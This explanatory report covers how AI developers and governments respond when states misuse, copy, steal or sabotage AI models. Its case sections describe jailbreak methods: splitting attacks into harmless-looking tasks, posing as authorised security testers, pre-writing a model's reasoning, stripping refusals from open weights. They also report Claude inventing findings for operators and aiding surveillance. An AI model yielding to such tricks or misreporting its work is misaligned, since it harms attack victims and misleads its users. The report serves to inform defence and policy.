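# How AI developers and governments respond when states misuse, steal or sabotage AI systems

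## What can a state do to an AI system, and who is expected to respond?

State threats to AI systems are the ways a government, or a group working for one, can use a commercial AI model for hostile purposes, copy its abilities, steal it or damage it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work on "AI security" dealt mostly with inputs that fool a classifier, when a model did one narrow job inside a larger product. Today a single model may handle customer service, software development and data analysis for the same firm, and its developer may have spent billions of dollars on the research behind it. The US intelligence community named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services in its 2024 Annual Threat Assessment, which the paper cites.

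### From training data to paying customer

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States. It starts with training data, a huge collection of text, computer code and images, much of it from the web. A training program feeds this data to the model in small pieces and has it predict what comes next. The program then measures the error and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next prediction slightly better. Over trillions of words, these adjustments produce a system that can write, program and reason. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

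Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds a copy can run and alter the model without paying for that training. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. Tens of thousands of these chips are housed in data centres that draw heavily on the local power supply. The weights themselves are compact. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the largest ones available for anyone to download are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

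Most customers use a model without getting access to its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer's computers, or those of a cloud company that resells the model, run it and return only the answer. The developer can therefore usually see what each account requested, and can cut the account off. The developer of an open-weight model, however, lets anyone download the weights and cannot withdraw access afterwards.

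### Where a state can act

The easiest way for a state to exploit an AI system is to open an account, using a false name or a middleman if the developer bars its country. It can then have the model draft propaganda, write code for a break-in or sort through stolen files. This is called misuse, the use of a model through ordinary or fraudulent access for purposes its developer forbids. The developer keeps control of the model and can close the account once someone notices.

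A customer can also use a model's answers to train another model. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival who sends millions of well-chosen requests to someone else's model can use the answers to build an imitation with part of its ability, without access to the weights.

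Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the original model. The thief might get in through the network, a supplier's equipment or an employee with the right access. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino warn that access to weights, training data and unpublished methods could let an adversary reproduce American capabilities, shorten its own research or look for weaknesses in systems already in use. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can train the refusals out of it. The think tank RAND grades protection against such theft on five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states.

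Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI system, its training, its data or the buildings and power it depends on. A state may want to deprive a rival of a model even if it would gain nothing from having the model itself. Methods range from drone strikes on data centres to secretly altering training data so that the finished model fails on a chosen subject.

Some of these acts are easier for the victim to notice than others. A hostile user, or someone copying the model through its outputs, leaves requests in the developer's logs, though perhaps spread over thousands of accounts. A careful thief may leave no trace. An explosion is hard to miss, but the effects of doctored data can look like an ordinary flaw in the model. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and a hostile user can run it on his own machines, where the developer can't see the requests.

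### Acting, sponsoring and tolerating

A state may misuse, steal or sabotage an AI system through its own people, such as intelligence officers. It may also sponsor an attack by paying, equipping or directing a contractor or a hacking group. The term "state actor" covers both government bodies and groups that work for them or with their backing. A state may also knowingly allow companies or criminals on its territory to continue attacking foreign systems.

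Whether a state directed an act or only tolerated it decides what the victim's government can fairly do in return. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's act counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state's knowledge of the act is not enough. The UN General Assembly has endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace. The US government can sanction a foreign spy agency or charge its officers, but they will probably never stand trial in the US. A private company whose government tolerates its conduct often has customers, suppliers and bank accounts abroad, so trade restrictions can hurt it far more.

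It can be hard to tell whether a state is behind an act or only tolerates it. In September 2026 a joint advisory from three American agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That phrase means that the government probably knew about the copying, not that it ordered it. On that wording alone, China tolerated the copying, and treating it as an act of the Chinese state would require more evidence.

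### The responders and their powers

The central difficulty is that private companies own the AI systems, while the attackers have the resources of governments. An intelligence service can work on one target for years, recruit insiders and tamper with hardware on its way to the buyer, all without fear of its own police. A company has a security budget, and staff who need daily access to the systems it is guarding. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no single company can handle these threats, and that some protections make no commercial sense for the company that would have to buy them, presumably because much of the loss from a theft would fall on the country and not on the shareholders. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from the paper's advice. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent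 reviewers look for signs of it in the paper. Rosen and Covino agree that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states, but this is their judgement and they give no test results.

The developers are nevertheless the first to respond, because they own the systems and see the traffic. Their threat-intelligence teams look for hostile users, and their security teams protect the model weights and the networks around them. Like any business, they can refuse a customer, close an account, warn other companies, sue, or call the authorities. American computer-crime law bars them, like anyone else, from breaking into the attacker's computers in return.

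Among US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, has come to work most closely with AI developers. In September 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems. The center's successor, the Super Intelligence Security Center, has the task of defending the nation's AI together with industry, universities and other agencies.

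The agency's newest power comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, officials build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and under its express terms the order cannot be read as creating a licensing scheme. The test measures what a model could do to others, and nothing in the order requires developers to protect their models' weights.

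Outsiders can see little of how this works. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that one official both sets the threshold and judges models against it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, which would slow the process somewhat, and leaving the final decision with the agencies. That seems a modest request, because the centres it names already do secret work for the government.

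The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives only for the computer systems of civilian federal agencies, so it can advise frontier developers but not give them orders. When it joined the September advisory on copying, its acting director "strongly" urged AI companies to protect their platforms, and all three immediate steps the agencies recommended were for the companies to carry out, as MeriTalk reported in *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions and foreign espionage in the United States. It can make arrests and, with a court's permission, search premises and seize servers. The executive order tells the Attorney General, to whom the FBI answers, to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into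 computers.

The Commerce Department has a stronger tool in export controls, which can stop American companies from selling chips or technology to named foreign buyers. It can also use them against an American developer. In June 2026 it briefly imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

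The department also houses the government's AI testing centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with much the same duties, as FedScoop noted in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre was then renamed again. NIST, the standards institute it belongs to, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now the new term covers the same technology as the old one, so "SI" in an American official text means AI. The centre cannot order companies to do anything, but it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of what their models could contribute to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons.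 It also examines adversaries' models for backdoors and helps to write security guidelines.

According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026), the centre receives $10 million a year (about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget), has had no permanent director since the summer and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre money and attention. Before the centre was renamed a second time, Rosen and Covino wrote that Congress should establish it in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

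The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that took its present name in February 2025. It tests models for serious risks, often before release, but only with the developers' consent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies that can hold a developer to a legal duty to protect its model. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents and to keep both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The AI Office has no power over a foreign intelligence service, and national security remains the responsibility of the EU's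 member states.

The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to talk. Neither can inspect a data centre or punish anyone. The Security Council could impose sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

### Attribution and deterrence

Most of what a government might do in response depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and being able to show it. Investigators of cyberattacks can often trace an attack to an intermediary but still have to find out who was using it. In the copying campaigns, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies sent their requests through resellers that strip out information about the user and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The developer has the account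 records and the government has the secret intelligence, and each may need the other's information to name a culprit. Even a government that is sure who was responsible may be unwilling to publish the proof, because that could expose its sources.

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack. Deterrence by denial does this by making an attack likely to fail, and it can work even if the attacker is never identified. Deterrence by punishment does it by threatening a penalty afterwards, so it works only if the attacker can be identified and believes the threat will be carried out.

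For AI systems, this splits the work between companies and governments, which do not answer to one another. Denial is mostly up to the companies, which decide how to guard the weights and whom to accept as a customer. Serious punishment, whether sanctions, prosecution or retaliation, is up to governments, which may hear of a break-in only if the company tells them. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage at the top of their list. In October 2026, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on questions that include how AI companies report breaches, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The recommendations are due early in 2027.

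## How do developers find and stop state-backed users of their models?

Requests to a commercial AI model pass through the developer's computers, so the developer may see a state-backed operation while a spy is still choosing targets or drafting the first fake news story, before any victim knows of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists six steps for finding and stopping such users on its *Threat Intelligence* page: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, describe much the same process.

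### From a suspicious account to a ban

The first clue is often in the account details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes several operators who hid their location behind virtual private networks (VPNs) or rented American servers. Some signed up with foreign phone numbers or randomly generated email addresses. Payment details can also help, because the networks that resell access to Claude often pay with stolen or virtual cards. None of this proves espionage, since many honest customers use VPNs. But the same people may well run accounts that share a server, and Anthropic tries to trace suspicious clusters of accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them all at once.

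Developers also look for clues in users' requests and the models' answers. They run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag or block text that looks like malware, weapons work or another forbidden use. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

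A user can get past a classifier by breaking a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware to use against people in Iran, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less well once the operator spread the work over many small sessions. Monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions should work better against this tactic. According to Hindustan Times, Google has built such monitors into Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, along with probes that read the model's internal activity.

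Some cases start with an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui who used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. For some traffic, developers have few records to review. The platform for life scientists sent its requests through a zero-data-retention service, which means nobody stores what the customer wrote.

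Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, for whom. Users often reveal a lot to the model. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies hid behind VPNs but told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. Users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. Investigators also look for traces on the open internet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that they found online activity targeting people in China and dissidents around the world that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT.

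Without such slips, developers have to judge who is responsible from language, choice of targets and working habits, all of which a careful state could imitate. The skill shown in an attack used to be another clue, but Anthropic now considers it unreliable because AI gives lone amateurs abilities that once suggested a government was involved.

Once the investigators have mapped an operation, the company bans every account it can link to the operation. The investigators write new detection rules based on the operators' habits and share indicators (technical traces such as server addresses and web domains) with other companies and sometimes with the authorities. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse of all kinds between March 2025 and March 2026, including misuse not linked to states. SecurityBrief US reported in September 2026 that Google had disabled accounts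 and other assets behind several campaigns.

### Who gets an account at all

Developers also try to keep state users out from the start. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. Since September 2025, its terms have also excluded companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported countries, wherever the companies are based, including a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it.

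Regional bans do little to stop a determined state. Many of the state-linked users in the September report were in countries where Claude is officially unavailable. They got in through VPNs or resellers, and other attackers used keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) stolen from paying customers. The trade in hijacked access is large enough that Google's November 2026 report has a name for it, "LLMJacking", as Hindustan Times noted. But a regional ban lets the company close an account without having to prove what the user was building. Anthropic cited its regional policy, alongside its rule against weapons work, when it banned a user in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo system.

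Vetting the users of the strongest models is a firmer barrier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to users it had checked. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that trusted defenders have used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved Mythos models or the related Fable models. This is consistent with vetting and stronger safeguards working, but Anthropic could only report the misuse it had noticed.

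### The GTG-1002 campaign

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

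The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, a version of the model that can run programs and use tools by itself. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, gave them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. To get past the model's training, the operators claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

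Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

Anthropic itself gives one reason to doubt how impressive the campaign was. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, giving the operators passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so they had to check everything. AI CERTs, a certification company, mentions unnamed researchers who urge caution because so little of Anthropic's account had been independently validated.

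Their complaint has merit. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let another security company search its own records for the same attackers. It based the 80 to 90 per cent figure on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not show the calculation or its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The figure also measures effort, which reveals little about who made the important decisions. People picked the targets, approved the break-ins and chose what to steal, and they mostly used ordinary tools that anyone can download.

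The doubts are more about how autonomously the AI acted and who was responsible than about whether the campaign happened. A company has little reason to invent a story in which someone could get its product to attack government agencies just by lying about their job. But it does have a reason to make the product sound powerful, and the report ends by advising security teams to use AI for defence.

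### Four state-linked cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because many of its cases include indicators. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

For the cyber cases, Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. It considers speed, scale and depth, which are roughly how fast an attacker gets from one stage to the next, how many targets he can handle at once, and how far he gets into each target and its data. The method doesn't produce a score. Nobody can rerun a campaign without the AI, so investigators have to judge what the same people could have done without it.

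The clearest example is a Russian-speaking espionage group, GTG-20006. Public reporting ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic considers its own attribution consistent with that reporting. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, along with drone manufacturers and their suppliers.

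People still set the group's targets, but AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Identifying a tool used to win defenders time, because the attackers had to build a new one by hand. Anthropic worries most about this gain in speed. The AI also helped to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

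Outside evidence supports part of this account. The group also attacked travellers through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft's threat researchers had described in July 2026. Their research is evidence that the technique exists, but it can't show how much of the work Claude did.

A user linked to Iran, GTG-30005, had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The material was public and included names of American personnel from military photo captions, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, ways to search commercial satellite images, and published flaws in equipment used on ships. A team of analysts could have collected all this by hand, so the AI mainly saved labour. Anthropic mentions no attack that used the handbooks. It banned the account and passed what it knew to government authorities. The same account had also been writing software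 for a mass-surveillance system inside Iran.

In the surveillance case GTG-14010, an operator aligned with the Chinese government spied on Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. He fed Claude messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels and had it pick out people who might be open to pressure, for example because they were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang. He then tried to recruit informants in Syrian Arabic, which he did not speak, with Claude translating the replies as they came in. Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, but complied with many of the others.

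Anthropic assesses with low confidence that this operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than one of its officers. Even a developer that can read the full conversations may be unable to tell a state's own officer from a contractor.

In Mali, Anthropic banned a user too late to have much effect. The user, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component, built at his request, writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The finished system runs in Mali on locally installed models, so closing his account did not affect it.

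### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), dated 25 August, announced a ban on a group of accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described bans on two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. One set of accounts in OpenAI's June reporting asked ChatGPT for code as well as text, including code that would log in to several social networks and manage the replies.

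A developer can learn a lot from a user whose request its model refuses. In an earlier case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from these requests that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

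Most of the propaganda Anthropic found drew little or no real attention. The widest audiences came through state media, which already had listeners before AI. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material that stays within a single community on one platform) to six. The radio operation in the Central African Republic reached category four.

Google can see more of what attackers do outside the chatbot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore find attackers who used another company's model. By May, Google was describing a move to AI on an "industrial" scale. In September it reported a campaign in which AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of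 login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

The November 2026 edition adds that attackers now use AI to study software updates around the clock. An update reveals the flaws it fixes, and an AI agent can use them to attack anyone who has not installed it yet. According to Hindustan Times, the report also describes how suspected North Korean hackers tampered with the settings of an AI coding tool so that starting it installed a backdoor. The developer could not have stopped this attack by banning accounts, because the hackers used the AI product itself to get into the victim's computer.

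Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* finds that AI has given attackers the advantage over defenders by increasing the speed and scale of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security software, advises defenders to invest in AI to keep up.

The companies largely agree that the attacks are familiar. Anthropic saw no operation that depended on a wholly new technique, and Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, makes the same point about known flaws that nobody has fixed. Google's agreement is useful evidence because the company sees victims' networks as well as its own model's traffic. The familiarity of the attacks is also a reason for less alarm, since ordinary measures such as software updates still block many of them if defenders apply them fast enough.

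### How much do the bans achieve?

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own successes. They choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. They also sell AI, so they benefit from their usual advice to buy more of it for defence. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Journalists and rival companies have confirmed some of the operators and methods, but only the developer can see what its model contributed.

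The cases that developers catch also reveal little about the ones they miss. More bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and outsiders can't tell which. Developers are probably more likely to catch careless people, such as those who tell a chatbot which ministry employs them. In biology, Anthropic similarly treats open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic also acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude, so an attacker who uses another company's model may never appear in its reports. Even careless users can continue for a long time. In one of several cases involving Chinese police and state security offices, Claude complied over many sessions before anything stopped the misuse.

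Banned users can come back. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of the ban in May 2026 and soon continued developing the platform under new identities. He also changed the software to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, saw this as a reminder that one company's safety rules have limited effect.

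Other investigators have met the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people the company banned increasingly seemed to use several models. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reported that the security company TrendAI followed an intruder who switched to a Chinese AI service when an American one became unreliable in the middle of an attack. A ban by one developer therefore needs the others to act on it, so developers need to share indicators of misuse.

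Bans are still useful. They interrupt operations, sometimes before these have found an audience, and developers can use the investigation behind a ban to warn victims who did not know that anyone was in their network. States also keep working to get access to American models, which suggests that the alternatives are still worse or less convenient. For example, a Chinese military researcher who built software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan as its default scenario, used Claude alongside a model running on his own network.

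### GLM-5.3 and the open-weight problem

That reason for optimism weakens as open-weight models improve. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. A state that runs it on its own machines has no account that the developer could close. Anthropic tested how well the model can attack software in isolated environments, and Kumari reports the results.

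In the main test, models had to build complete working attacks on known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users, succeeded in 56 of 410 (14 per cent). The difference could be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack after 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40.

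GLM-5.3 has safeguards and refused a plainly malicious request. But it complied with 64 per cent of requests that claimed to be part of an authorised security exercise, and with 92 per cent when the researchers wrote the opening of its reasoning. They also made an altered copy of the model with its tendency to refuse stripped out. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent, while general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published similar copies within days of the launch. Anthropic says the same tricks did not work on its safeguarded Claude models, and outsiders cannot strip out those models' refusals because they do not have the weights.

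Anthropic competes with Zhipu and earns its money from closed models, so these results need outside confirmation. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, provided some on 17 September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic wants governments to test such models independently and developers to put safeguards around them.

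Defenders of open models can answer that the same ability also helps people find and fix flaws. A hospital or a small country's government that Anthropic has not admitted to its vetted programme can download GLM-5.3 today and search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to a foreign company. Openness also makes a model easier to examine. Anthropic could measure how easily GLM-5.3's refusals can be removed because Zhipu had published the weights, and no outsider can run that experiment on Claude.

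These are good arguments for giving more defenders access to strong models. They are weaker arguments for releasing the weights of the most capable models immediately, because a hostile state can download them the same day and may have more people ready to use them. If CAISI's estimate is right, restricting such a model to vetted users gives defenders a few months before others can have something similar. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, describing China's open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight". Investigators of one AI-driven campaign against organisations in Taiwan could not determine which model the attackers had used.

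## What can a developer do when its own government wants uses it forbids?

A developer can ban a foreign spy without asking anyone, but its own government is often a customer with a signed contract and can punish a supplier that refuses a request. The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The lawsuits that followed made much of the private correspondence public.

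### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser rules than those for the public. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

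In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic publicly described the exceptions as "mass domestic surveillance of Americans" and "fully autonomous weapons". Read literally, these words allow the military to use Claude for spying on foreigners and in weapons that a person decides to fire. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models could remove the first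 objection but not the second.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic had said in early March, before Michael gave this account, that the bans covered broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. A flat ban would give it no such part, but if the Pentagon has to request exceptions, the company gets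 a say in the middle of an operation, and the Pentagon had reason to dislike that.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence. He was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger and indispensable. Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

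The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, relying on two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

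Michael had written the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. One designation relies on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement statute that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. The other relies on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts.

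In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and both public orders in March, then ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down afterwards.

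The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, read ambiguities in the law (FASCSA) in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that FASCSA does not require malice, so a supplier whose model might fail the military in action can be a risk even if it means no harm. The dissenting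 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malice.

The evidence for that risk was thin. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer an agency's researchers, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a planned operation would break its terms. In the California record, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. The remark about the operation came from an unnamed executive talking to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. A developer could train a hidden bias into its next model. But the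 government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so this reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude any of its AI suppliers.

The courts also disagree about motive. Lin found that the company's public statements, more than its bargaining position, had provoked the punishment. The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim. Its April order had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Motive decides the constitutional claim, because the government may drop a supplier over its terms but may not punish it for criticism. Hegseth's announcement supports Lin's reading, since it attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" at length.

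Neither court had to decide whether the two disputed uses are lawful, or what terms a developer may attach to its model. Both sides accept that the Pentagon can choose its own AI supplier. For now, the Pentagon can also keep Anthropic out of its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on the company's business.

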